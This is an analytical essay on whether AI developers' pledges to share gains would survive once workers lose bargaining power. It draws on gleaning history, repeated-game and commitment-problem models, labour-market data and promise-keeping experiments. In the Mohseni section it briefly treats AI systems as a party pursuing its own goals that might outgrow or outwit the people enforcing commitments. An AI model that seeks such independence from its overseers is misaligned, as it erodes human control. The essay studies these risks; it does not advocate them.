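# Do voluntary promises to share gains last when the beneficiaries lose bargaining power? Enclosure, gleaning and the pledges of AI developers

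## The question and the terms it needs

Gleaning is gathering the grain that harvesters leave in a field, and many poor families in eighteenth-century England relied on it for part of their bread. In 1788 the Court of Common Pleas held that the poor had no right to glean at common law, the law that judges build up from past decisions, so farmers could choose whether to let them in.

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have said that everyone will share in the gains from their systems. Are those promises like the gleaners' access to the field, which was real while it lasted but depended on someone else's willingness to continue it? The worry is greater with AI because the systems that would produce the gains might also do the work by which most people now earn a living. Economists and political scientists call the general difficulty a commitment problem. A party whose power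 is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will later be able to change them.

### Promises and bargaining power

Suppose a restaurant owner promises her cook $550 a week for as long as the restaurant stays open. The cook is the beneficiary, the person who receives a share if she keeps the promise. She makes $1,000 a week before paying him, and would make $400 if she cooked a shorter menu herself. He could earn $500 at a nearby hotel. Her $400 and his $500 are their outside options, meaning what each would get if they stopped working together. His bargaining power is his ability to get better terms because she would lose something without an agreement. She would make $600 a week less before wages if he left, so that is the most she would pay him, and any wage between $500 and $600 leaves both better off than parting.

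While she needs him in the kitchen, the promise is self-enforcing, meaning that she keeps it without a court forcing her to, because breaking it would leave her with less money. She has $450 a week left if she pays him and would have $400 if she lost him.

Then she buys a machine that cooks nearly as well, and with it she can make $950 without him. Keeping the promise now costs her $500 a week. His outside option is unchanged, since the hotel would still hire him, but he has lost almost all his bargaining power over her. If she keeps paying him $550, it must be for some reason other than his cooking, such as that she is fond of him, the regulars would object, or he has the promise in writing. If the hotel buys the same machine, he loses his outside option too. A worker displaced by one machine can usually look for an employer who still needs him, but the fear about AI is that there would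 be no such employer.

### Who can change a promise, and who can sue

A voluntary promise is an undertaking to share that the promiser can change or drop without anyone being able to compel payment. An enforceable claim is a right to payment that someone other than the payer can make good through a court or a public authority. Plenty of arrangements fall in between, and what places them is who can change the terms and who can sue. The law differs between countries, but the usual position in England and the United States is roughly this:

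| Form of the promise | Who can change it | Who can sue if the money stops |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The speaker, at any time | As a rule, nobody |
| Company policy or charter | Directors; for a charter, usually shareholders too | Shareholders, or a public official if the company is a charity; rarely the beneficiaries |
| Contract or trust | The parties to the contract, by agreement; for a trust, whoever its terms or a court allow | The parties, and sometimes outsiders whom the contract names; a trust's beneficiaries, or a public official if the trust is charitable |
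| Statute or constitution | The legislature; for a constitution, by a harder procedure | Anyone to whom the law gives a claim, and the authority that collects the money |

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of policy ideas, has the stated aim of "ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone". This is a public statement with no amount or date, and nobody could sue for payment on the basis of it. A regulator can sometimes pursue a company for misleading the public, but that rarely gets the people who believed the statement a share of the profits.

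A charter is firmer, though it mostly binds insiders to one another. Shareholders are best placed to sue over it, but they have the least reason to complain that too little money is going to outsiders. Contracts and trusts can give beneficiaries a claim of their own. A trust, in which a trustee holds property and must use it for the beneficiaries, suits a promise to everyone on earth better than a contract does. But if the trust is charitable and its beneficiary is the public at large, an official such as an attorney general normally decides whether to sue.

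A statute takes the decision away from the payer, but the legislature that created a tax or a dividend can repeal it. Entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to repeal than ordinary law, slows a determined legislature but does not stop it. Under a stronger legal form, the beneficiaries therefore depend on courts, officials and voters instead of the payer. How much safer this makes them depends on their influence over those people.

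### Leverage other than work

Leverage here means any particular source of bargaining power. The cook had leverage because he could withhold his labor by walking out. People also get leverage from votes, unrest, consumer spending, ownership and legal rights, and automation would not affect all of these equally.

Consumer spending looks the most fragile. Customers can leave a company that breaks its word, but most of them pay with wages, so they would lose much of this leverage if they lost their wages. Ownership doesn't depend on work, since shareholders receive dividends for holding shares, but most people own very little. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite Gini coefficients for the United States, which run from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything: 0.42 for income before redistribution,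 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. They expect the ownership of AI services to be more unequal than that of capital in general, because training a leading model costs so much that a handful of companies dominate the market.

People without jobs can still vote, but where they can vote depends on where they live. A promise to benefit everyone covers people in countries with no leading AI company to tax, who cannot vote in the countries that have one. Rioters can threaten property and public order even if they have no labor to withhold, though the force of their threat depends partly on whether police and soldiers will act against them. Legal rights, such as a pension entitlement, last as long as courts enforce them and legislators leave them in place.

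People who lose the power to withhold labor may therefore still have other leverage. A retired teacher has no work to withhold, but she can still vote, spend money and legally claim her pension, and she may own shares. Most farm laborers in 1788 could not vote. If a group in the historical record lost its share, that may be partly because it never had some of these other kinds of leverage. Either the payer's good faith or the group's remaining leverage could help explain why a group kept its share.

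### Do people still supply labor that someone needs?

The question about promises rests on a condition: that most people no longer supply labor that anyone needs. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka give that condition a precise form. In their model, production takes physical capital (machines, buildings, computing hardware) and a cognitive input $S$ that directs it. Human work $H$ and AI together supply the cognitive input:

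$$S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)\,AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on human work, and $\omega$ measures how easily AI can replace it. If $\omega$ is negative, the two are complements. $S$ then falls to zero as $H$ does, however much AI there is, so a strike by everyone would stop production. If $\omega$ is between 0 and 1, AI is a substitute. When $H$ is zero, $S$ is still $(1-\beta)^{1/\omega}AI$, so production would continue during such a strike.

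Growiec and colleagues also allow for a transition in which only some essential tasks still need people. During that transition, withholding labor would still give bargaining power, but only to people who can do those tasks. Once AI can do every essential task, the labor share (the part of national income paid for work) falls toward zero, as long as AI grows faster than human work. People might still have jobs then, since some may accept any wage. The authors consider full automation plausible but say it has not happened.

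Current employment figures agree with them. In October 2026, 21.1 million people in Canada had jobs, almost unchanged from the month before, and the employment rate was 60.5% (Statistics Canada, *Labour Force Survey, October 2026*, 2026). *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used US payroll records from the company ADP and found no economy-wide loss of jobs associated with AI.

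They did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks AI can most readily do or assist. In less exposed occupations, employment of the same age group grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it is largest where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

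Researchers dispute how much of this AI has caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined the 2025 version of the study and called its diagnosis flawed. In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap remains after they exclude technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work. They also concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP sample does.

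The French evidence is similar. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the study's headline figure as 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts are also ending, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment.

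Statistics Canada is more skeptical. Its November 2026 study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier agency paper, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's potential exposure to AI.

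Head counts can miss a loss of bargaining power. The Bank of Canada reports that unemployed workers have found it harder to get jobs in highly exposed occupations, but that people lose or leave such jobs at about the same rate as elsewhere. People still working in those occupations therefore have worse outside options than before, which layoff statistics would not show. If employers were exploiting this, pay would probably suffer, but so far Brynjolfsson and colleagues see the adjustment mainly in employment rather than in base pay. On present evidence, some young people have lost bargaining power when looking for work, while most people with jobs have kept theirs.

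The strongest reason to take the condition seriously is a forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect that 2027 will probably bring an AI system so good that a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than do without it, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. They moved their dates earlier mainly because of an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of that size was below 4% in even the most aggressive of the forecasters' own models.

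The payroll data and the forecast are compatible. Payroll records up to June 2026 reflect what employers had done with the AI then available, and *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from DG Trésor, the French Treasury, describes adoption by firms as still modest. The forecast is about what AI will be able to do, not how employers will have used it, and it covers only white-collar work. Growiec and colleagues note that a shortage of robots could even benefit manual workers for a while. If the forecast is right, though, promises that developers made in 2026 could be tested within a few years.

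### What counts as a promise surviving

A promise to share survives if the promiser pays it, at the promised level, after the beneficiaries have lost their leverage. Announcing a fund does not count as payment. Payments made while the beneficiaries can still walk out, as the cook could before the machine came, are weak evidence that the promise will last. Much of what companies say names no level, so there is no way to judge whether they have paid less than they promised. Paying half breaks part of the promise and belongs in a separate category from stopping altogether. So does stopping because the money has run out, since bankruptcy would have ended the payments whatever leverage the beneficiaries had.

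In practice, beneficiaries seldom lose all their leverage. People who can no longer bargain by withholding labor commonly keep some other source of leverage. If they are still paid, this shows at most that the promise outlasted the need for their work.

No single kind of evidence covers the whole test. Theorists can work out when keeping a promise pays, but they have to assume what the promiser wants. Experimenters can remove a recipient's power to refuse and change nothing else, but the sums are small and the experiments usually last about an hour. The history of gleaning and enclosure in Britain involves real stakes over decades, but several things changed at once, and farmers in 1788 still needed workers at harvest. Pensioners and the citizens of oil states receive money that does not depend on their current work, but many of them have legal claims or votes to defend it with. The AI developers'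 conduct is the most direct evidence, but it is also the shortest record, and all of it comes from years when the companies still needed employees and paying customers.

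## Theory: when a promise to share enforces itself

The restaurant owner paid her cook as long as losing him would have cost her more than his wage. That comparison covered a single week, but a promise to share runs for years, and a payer that breaks it may keep losing workers, customers and goodwill long afterward. Economists study such promises with a repeated game, a model in which the same parties face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what happened earlier.

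### The payer's choice

Suppose a company has promised its workers a share of $s$ million dollars a year. Each year the workers do the work first, and then the company decides whether to pay. Their labor is worth $v$ more to the company than its best substitute, which may be a machine or other workers. The company's reputation for keeping its word is worth $R$ a year in better treatment from customers, recruits and officials. For simplicity, suppose the workers get nothing besides the share.

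If the company defaults, it loses both $v$ and $R$ in every later year. In each year of default, including the first, a court or public authority also makes it pay a penalty $f$ with probability $q$. The discount factor $d$ is today's value of a dollar due next year, so $d = 0.9$ means 90 cents.

Defaulting saves $s$ this year and every year after, which is worth

$$s + ds + d^2s + \dots = \frac{s}{1-d}$$

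It costs $v + R$ from next year on, since the company already has this year's work, and an expected penalty of $qf$ every year starting now:

$$\frac{d(v+R)}{1-d} + \frac{qf}{1-d}$$

The company does at least as well by paying if the saving is no larger than the cost. Multiplying both by $1-d$ gives the condition

$$s \le d(v+R) + qf$$

The right-hand side is the limit, the largest share that the company will go on paying. Here it is for a promise of $s = 20$, with $d = 0.9$ and $R = 5$:

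| Extra value of the workers, $v$ | Expected penalty, $qf$ | Limit | Does the company pay 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 94.5 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 13.5 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | No |
| 0 | 30 (a penalty of 60, half the time) | 34.5 | Yes |

Without a penalty, the company stops once $v$ drops below about 17.2. The workers still add something at that point, but less than they cost. When $v$ is zero, patience doesn't help, because even a company that valued next year's dollar as highly as today's would have a limit of only 5.

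A legal claim can keep the company paying after it stops needing the workers, but only if the penalty is still enforced. With $v$ at zero and $f$ at 60, the limit is $4.5 + 60q$, so the company pays only if $q$ is at least $15.5/60$, or about 0.26. If the authority loses half its staff and $q$ drops from 0.5 to 0.2, the limit falls to 16.5 and the payments stop.

These limits are also generous to the workers, because they assume that all of them leave after a default and never come back. Workers who would return after a year, or who could not agree to walk out together, could enforce only a smaller share.

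### Why payment today is weak evidence

The company's decision depends on how useful it expects the workers to be next year. Suppose that each year there is a probability $h$ that a new machine will permanently reduce $v$ to zero by the next year. With no penalty, the limit while the workers are still useful becomes $d((1-h)v + R)$. If $v$ is 100 and $h$ is one half, the limit is 49.5. The company therefore pays its 20 every year until the first year it can do without the workers, when it stops. Until then, its record looks the same as that of a company that would have paid forever.

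If everybody knows the year the machine will arrive, the promise fails sooner. In the last year before it arrives, the company has no future work to protect by paying, so it will not pay. Workers who foresee this will not work that year, which leaves the company with no reason to pay in the year before either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present.

So far the company has cared only about money. Now let its owners value each dollar that the workers receive at $a$ dollars of their own, where $a$ is between 0 and 1. Paying $s$ then costs them only $(1-a)s$, and the condition becomes

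$$(1-a)s \le d(v+R) + qf$$

With $v$ at zero and no penalty, owners keep paying 20 only if $a$, their affection for former employees, is at least 0.775, which is high. If $a$ is 0.3, they would pay about 6.4 at most. Experiments can test whether people care this much about recipients who can do nothing for them.

### The commitment problem

A company may sincerely promise to share gains with its workers while it needs them, then stop paying once a machine replaces them. The political scientist James Fearon gives the standard account of this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), using the example of two states that dispute territory.

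One of the states will soon be stronger. It would like to promise not to use its new strength to demand more, since the other state might otherwise attack at once. But once stronger, it will gain by demanding more, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. If the shift in power is large enough compared with what the weakening state would lose by fighting a war, that state fights now, although both would prefer a lasting settlement. Fearon stresses that it does so even if it never expects to be attacked, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown. Neither side misreads the other's motives, so better communication would not help.

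In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism underlies models of coups, civil wars and revolutions. In each, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by avoiding a fight.

His reasoning carries over to automation. Suppose that owners and workers divide an income of 1 a year, worth 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. By blocking the machines now, the workers could secure 5, though the fight would destroy part of the total. Once the machines are running, the owners could secure 9 whatever the workers did, so a promise to accept less would not be credible. The most the owners can credibly offer today is all of this year's income plus $0.9 \times (10 - 9)$ for the future, or 1.9. That is less than 5, so the workers do better by blocking the machines. If the owners could secure only 5 next year, they could credibly offer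 up to 5.5, which is more than the workers could get by blocking the machines, and there would be a deal.

Fearon mentions one solution. A rising state can give away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they let their rivals take compensating territory. A company could do the equivalent by handing over some ownership or control now, rather than promising to pay money later. That is a much bigger concession, which may be why companies find it easier to promise money.

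### Why elites gave away the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, apply this logic to a real concession. Between 1832 and 1884, the British elite gave the vote to people who could be expected to use it to tax the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson ask why the elite didn't keep the vote to itself and promise to help the poor instead.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite holds power, and the poor majority can overthrow it only in years when conditions favor unrest. The elite can prevent a revolt by redistributing money while the danger lasts, or it can extend the vote, which lets the poor set taxes themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson corrected the paper in 2018, in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*, but a small example is enough to show the logic.

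Suppose the elite can hand over at most 10 in a year of unrest and hands over nothing in quiet years. A revolution would be worth 50 to the poor, with a discount factor of 0.9 again. If each later year has a one-in-five chance of unrest, the handouts are worth $10 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 10/0.1 = 28$, and the poor revolt unless they get something better. The vote would bring them 10 every year, worth 100, so they accept it. If the chance of unrest is three in five, the handouts are worth 64, which is more than a revolution, and the elite can keep its monopoly on power. Oddly, then, the elite has to share power when unrest is rare, because the poor can expect too few future handouts. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state without extending the vote, while Britain and France extended it.

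Some of the history fits well. Earl Grey, the prime minister, told Parliament in 1831, "The Principal of my reform is to prevent the necessity of revolution." Riots in Hyde Park in July 1866 came shortly before the Reform Act of 1867, which enlarged the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, though that period included a world war. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that more liberal values among elites, competition between factions for new supporters, and middle-class pressure for reform probably all played a part, especially in votes for women. But they argue that fear of revolution was the main reason for giving the vote to poorer people.

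If AI displaces workers quickly, their power to disrupt may be greatest during the transition and fade later. That would make it the rare kind of threat, and money handed out at its peak would be little evidence of what workers would receive in later years. People in that position would do better to press for something that lasts. The vote lasts in the model because of an assumption that the elite cannot take it back. In practice it sometimes can, as in France, which introduced universal male suffrage in 1849 and took the vote away from 2.8 million men with new restrictions in 1850.

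### What exchange can protect

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when a weaker party stays at least as well off as it was before AI. The two parties in his main model are humanity and AI systems that act as if they pursue their own goals. He then applies the model to relations between people, which is the version relevant to promises by companies. If AI remains a tool, the stronger party is whoever controls it, and the model's measure of alignment becomes a measure of how much those people care about everyone else.

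The two sides divide one unit of resources. Without the weaker side's cooperation, the stronger side can produce only a fraction $\theta$ of its full output, so $\theta$ measures its independence. If the stronger side doesn't care about the weaker side, it will give up at most $1 - \theta$, because that is all the cooperation adds. Suppose the weaker side needs a share of 0.3 to live as well as it did before AI. Exchange can protect it at $\theta = 0.6$, when the stronger side will give up as much as 0.4, but not at $\theta = 0.8$, when the limit is 0.2. The weaker side may need a smaller share as AI makes resources more productive, but at full independence ($\theta = 1$) the stronger side won't trade even a tiny share for its cooperation.

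The weaker side's ability to do damage can fill part of the gap. If it could destroy 15% of the stronger side's potential output, the amount available at $\theta = 0.8$ would rise from 0.2 to 0.35. This works like the penalty in the repeated game, except that Mohseni measures damage relative to what the stronger side can produce. A strike or riot that costs a fixed sum therefore protects the weaker side less as AI output grows.

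Even when a good bargain is possible, the weaker side may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. For people, that can be less than they had before AI, for instance because the other side outbids them for land and energy. A strong enough bargainer offers them only enough to keep them cooperating.

Mohseni also proves that a supplier who can be undercut gets only its outside option, however badly the other side needs what it sells. If ten cooks were equally good and each could earn $500 at the hotel, the restaurant owner would pay $500, even though cooking was worth $600 to her. Workers can escape this by bargaining together, which is why $v$ in the repeated game has to be the value of the workers together, and why a union can enforce a promise that its members could not enforce individually. By the same result, whoever controls a bottleneck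 has an advantage. In his computed example, a small elite that controls computing hardware keeps its standard of living until AI is almost independent, while everyone else comes to rely on goodwill much earlier, a difference that an average over the whole population would hide.

His commitment result follows Fearon's logic. Humans can halt the transition to more independent AI after the first of two periods, and they do so if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than halting would. Halting sometimes leaves both sides worse off, and a credible promise about the later division would prevent that loss. But the promise has to bind a party that may later be able to outwit its enforcers, and its terms depend on how strong each side is when they agree to it. Mohseni concludes that such a commitment is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage.

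He accepts that laws could protect everyone else after they had lost their leverage, provided those laws still bound the stronger party, but somebody has to enforce them. Binding institutions, he writes, "move the alignment question to the enforcer". For a company that has promised to share, the question becomes why judges, police and legislators would go on making it pay.

He acknowledges that several of his premises are assumptions, including that AI will become more independent of people and that people will become less able to make it worse off. Neither need happen if new tasks for people keep appearing. His more alarming result, that the care required approaches perfection as AI grows more capable, applies only to a party with insatiable goals. That seems to describe a hypothetical machine with an open-ended goal better than it describes most shareholders, who can run out of things they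 want to buy. But some people want power without limit, and they are probably overrepresented among those who seek control of large companies.

### When the enforcer stops needing people too

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry about the state as enforcer. States have long needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the paper argues that this need has done as much as elections to make states serve their citizens. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI systems for policing and administration would need its citizens much less. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI for decisions that few voters could follow. Protests would become easier to predict and stop, and the state would have fewer soldiers who might refuse an order.

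In the repeated game, therefore, $q$ may fall along with $v$. The last row of the table assumed that the two were independent, so the authorities still imposed the penalty half the time even though $v$ was zero. If they did so because they needed the workers' taxes and cooperation, that situation would not last.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish losing relative influence from losing basic necessities. People might live comfortably on dividends or public payments for a long time while their say over the economy shrank to almost nothing. A promise to share could seem to be working throughout that period, with every payment arriving on time, even as the recipients lost the means to object if the payments stopped.

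*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues more bluntly that powerful actors care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power. Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly. A government funded by oil gains little revenue by educating its citizens, and they expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to have even less incentive to invest in people.

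Their own evidence is mixed, however. They quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's research on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head. Oman expanded its public services rapidly, while most people in Equatorial Guinea remained in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by how rulers judge the threats to their survival. So what people can do to a ruler still matters, even when the ruler does not need them economically. Where voters can remove a government, automation would take away its economic reason for caring about them but leave the political one, at least for a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* is more worrying because it explains how the political reason could weaken too.

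The need for customers with money to spend gives a company with competitors only a weak motive to share, though a popular argument holds that it will force companies to do so. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the market. With ten equal firms, each bears a tenth of the damage it does. Each firm profits from automating whatever the others do, so no voluntary agreement among them to hold back enforces itself. The same arithmetic applies to sharing. If a firm gives people $100 and they spend half of it in a market that ten firms divide equally, the firm gets back $5 in sales. Even a monopolist would get back only $50.

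### Growth and the price of sharing

The strongest objection to this pessimism is that growth could make a decent share almost free to provide. A promise of 20 takes 2% of a company's income if it earns 1,000, but only 0.002% if it earns 1,000,000. A company that rich would seem to have little reason to break its promise. Drago and Laine's own best case is a far richer and more unequal Norway, where abundance gives everyone a high standard of living.

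Even when the payment is small relative to the company's income, the company still needs a reason to make it. The condition $s \le d(v+R) + qf$ does not include the payer's total income. A company with a million still has 20 more if it defaults, and with $v$ at zero and no penalty, the most it will keep paying is still 4.5. Mohseni answers the objection similarly, agreeing that growth makes people cheap to satisfy but arguing that a party that neither needs them nor cares about them loses something on every unit it leaves them.

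Where there is some care, though, growth changes a great deal. Suppose that an extra dollar matters less to the owners the more they have, and that they give a small weight $a$ to the income $c$ of people who have no other. If the owners start with $Y$, they choose $c$ to maximize

$$\ln(Y - c) + a\ln c$$

which gives $c = aY/(1+a)$. To give 20 out of 1,000 they need a weight of about 0.02. Out of 1,000,000, a weight of 0.00002 is enough. On these assumptions the objection succeeds against nearly everyone who is not completely indifferent. It has no force against an owner whose weight is exactly zero, or against a company whose managers feel bound to maximize profit whatever they privately care about.

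Growth might also raise $R$, because a bigger company has more to lose from a bad reputation. If the value of its reputation grew a thousandfold with the business, from 5 to 5,000, the limit would be 4,500 and the company would still have reason to keep a promise of 20. That depends on whether the people whose good opinion the company needs still care about the promise.

How cheap sharing becomes also depends on what the company promised. A fixed standard of living gets cheaper to provide as output grows, but a promise of 2% of the gains always costs 2% of them. Even a fixed standard of living requires land, food and energy, and AI companies may want the same land and energy. That competition also matters for the hope that people whom the owners no longer need could go on working for one another. Mohseni accepts that they would be no worse off than before AI, provided that nobody took the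 resources they live on or outbid them for those resources.

### What the models leave open

With $v$ at zero, any one of three things would be enough to sustain a promise of 20: a reputation worth at least 22.2 a year, a penalty of 60 that the authorities impose at least 26% of the time, or owners who value a dollar to the recipients at 78 cents or more. Smaller amounts can also be enough in combination. For example, the promise would just hold with a reputation worth 10 a year, a 10% chance of the penalty and owners who value a dollar to the recipients at 30 cents. Theory shows how these quantities combine, but not how large any of them is.

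The values of $R$ here are invented, and a real value would depend on who does business with the company. A developer that sells mostly to other companies may lose little by disappointing the public. For $q$, the useful evidence is what courts and legislatures have done when the people asking for enforcement were poor or had no vote. Care is the hardest to measure from outside, because a company that needs its workers and a company that cares about them both pay. Care is also a trait of particular people, who may have sold their shares by the time the promise costs them anything.

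## Laboratory experiments: sharing when the recipient cannot refuse

The repeated-game condition shows how much owners would have to care about former employees to keep paying them, but not whether anyone cares that much. Economists have measured something close to this concern in the laboratory, using two games that differ only in whether the recipient can refuse an offer.

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives one person, the proposer, a sum such as $10, and the proposer offers part of it to an anonymous stranger. If the stranger accepts, both keep their shares, but if the stranger refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the stranger cannot refuse and receives whatever the first person, now called the dictator, chooses to give.

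A recipient who can refuse has bargaining power, as the restaurant cook does. Even a selfish proposer has reason to make a decent offer, because most recipients turn down offers of a fifth of the money or less. A selfish dictator, whose recipient cannot refuse, would give nothing. The difference between what proposers and dictators give therefore shows how much of the sharing depends on the recipient's power to refuse.

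### How much people give without being made to

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) compared the ultimatum and dictator games directly in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*. When they paid subjects real money, offers were significantly higher in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, so fairness alone could not explain them. But few dictators were entirely selfish. When they had $10 to divide, 79% gave something, 20% gave half and the most common gift was $3, according to Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) in *Dictator game giving*.

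*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled 616 treatments (versions of the experiment) and found that dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average. About 36% gave nothing and about 17% gave exactly half. A newer meta-analysis by Doñate-Buendía and colleagues, which *Synchronous Smiles and Hearts* uses as a benchmark, covered 136 studies and found an average of 29.6%.

*Social preferences across different populations*, a 2017 conference paper, analyzes both games together, using 96 observations of the ultimatum game and 144 of the dictator game, each set from about 30 countries. *Competing fairness ideals underlie wealth inequality across decision contexts*, from 2024, reports a direct comparison in which people divided $1.

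| Evidence | Share offered when the recipient can refuse | Share given when the recipient cannot |
|---|---|---|
| *Social preferences across different populations*, all countries | 42.6% | 30.6% |
| The same analysis, prediction for the least developed country | 42.5% | 36.5% |
| The same analysis, prediction for the most developed country | 38.3% | 20.6% |
| *Competing fairness ideals underlie wealth inequality across decision contexts* | 44% | 28% |

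In the pooled data, people who could not refuse got a little over 25% less than people who could. In the most developed countries, where the leading AI companies are, they got almost 50% less. In the least developed, the gap was too small to be statistically significant. Experimenters in poorer countries more often work outside laboratories, where dictators give more, but dictators in more developed countries still gave less after the analysis allowed for that.

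A person who depended on hundreds of dictators could count on getting close to the average of 28%, but a person who depended on only one would have about a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. The second case is closer to that of AI, because only a handful of companies develop leading models.

A less familiar experiment had a much bleaker result. Bolton and Zwick (1995) had proposers choose between dividing $4 equally and taking the larger part. The uneven splits ranged from $2.20 and $1.80 to $3.80 and 20 cents. In one version, if the recipient refused an uneven split, neither player got any money. In the other, a recipient who refused lost only their own share. Over the last five rounds, 30% of games in the first version ended with the recipient accepting an uneven split. In the second version, all of them did, even when dividing the money equally would have cost the proposer only 20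 cents.

Bolton and colleagues found that dictators decide how much to give out of the money available in the whole session, rather than game by game. This may explain why Bolton and Zwick's proposers were so much less generous than ordinary dictators. They played ten games, and even the uneven splits left the recipients with something, so they may have felt they had already given enough. Dictators with several recipients also made little effort to treat them equally. People seem to have a total in mind that they are willing to give, which is a poor basis for a promise to everyone.

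### Promises that nobody can enforce

None of those dictators had promised anything. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg let people make promises that they would lose money by keeping. One player may send a message to another, who then decides whether to trust the sender. If trusted, the sender chooses between keeping $14, which leaves the partner with nothing, and an option called Roll, which pays the sender $10 and gives the partner a five-in-six chance of $12. Rolling therefore costs the sender $4 and brings the partner $10 on average. Many senders promised to Roll, and players in that role chose Roll more often when they could send messages than when they could not.

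Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, used the same choice with euros instead of dollars but removed the partner's decision whether to trust, so recipients had no power. Pairs of students exchanged short messages before a random draw made one of them the dictator. In preliminary sessions, 51% of dictators chose Roll when they could not communicate beforehand and 74% when they could.

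This is about as close as a laboratory comes to the commitment problem. Both students made their promises while either might have needed the other's goodwill. Then one of them got all the power, and most of those who had promised kept their word. But keeping it cost them fairly little. Rolling is worthwhile for anyone who values the recipient's euro at 40 cents or more, whereas the company in the repeated game, with no other reason to pay, would do so only if its owners valued a recipient's dollar at about 78 cents or more.

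There are two main explanations for why people keep such promises. Charness and Dufwenberg favored guilt aversion, in which people dislike disappointing others and a promise matters because it raises the other person's expectations. The rival explanation is that people want to keep their word whatever the other person expects. The two are hard to tell apart because a promise normally creates both an obligation and an expectation.

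Vanberg separated them by swapping partners. In his main experiment, 192 subjects each played eight rounds, with a different partner every time. After the partners had exchanged messages, he gave half of the dictators a new recipient. These dictators knew about the swap and could read the messages their new recipient had exchanged with someone else. The recipients did not know about it, so those who had received a promise expected as much as before.

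Dictators who still faced the person they had made a promise to chose Roll 73% of the time. Those who had made a promise but then faced a new recipient, to whom somebody else had made a promise, chose Roll 54% of the time, even though they thought this recipient expected about as much. The figure was almost the same, 52%, when the new recipient had received no promise.

If guilt aversion explains why people keep promises, a company's managers can make a promise easier to break by gradually lowering expectations, for example by talking about "access" where they used to talk about income. If people want to keep their word, lowering expectations won't help, but the promise may weaken when the person who made it leaves. A new chief executive who inherits a predecessor's pledge is in roughly the position of Vanberg's reassigned dictators. The comparison is imperfect because Vanberg's strangers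 had no institution in common, while a new chief executive may feel bound by a promise made on the company's behalf.

Vanberg's experiment has not settled the question either. Later experiments suggest that recipients' expectations matter if the promiser is still dealing with the person who received the promise. That would explain why expectations seemed irrelevant after partners were swapped. It would not help the recipient's successors if the promise were broken, since on either view the promise ties the promiser only to the person who received it.

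Some evidence suggests that promises themselves do less than the 23-point rise implies. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* found that people who made promises behaved better than people who did not, but that average behavior was no worse when only messages without promises were allowed. Trustworthy people may be more willing to promise. Vanberg's data count against that explanation, because promisers were no more generous than the others after a swap. But his 23-point rise comes from comparing conversation with silence, so some of it may be due to the conversation rather than the promise.

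Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, found something similar when they replaced free-form messages with a ready-made promise that players could send or not. People who could send only this promise behaved much as people did when they could send no messages. A corporate mission statement seems closer to the ready-made promise than to a personal message between two students, because a company addresses it to billions of people in wording its lawyers have approved.

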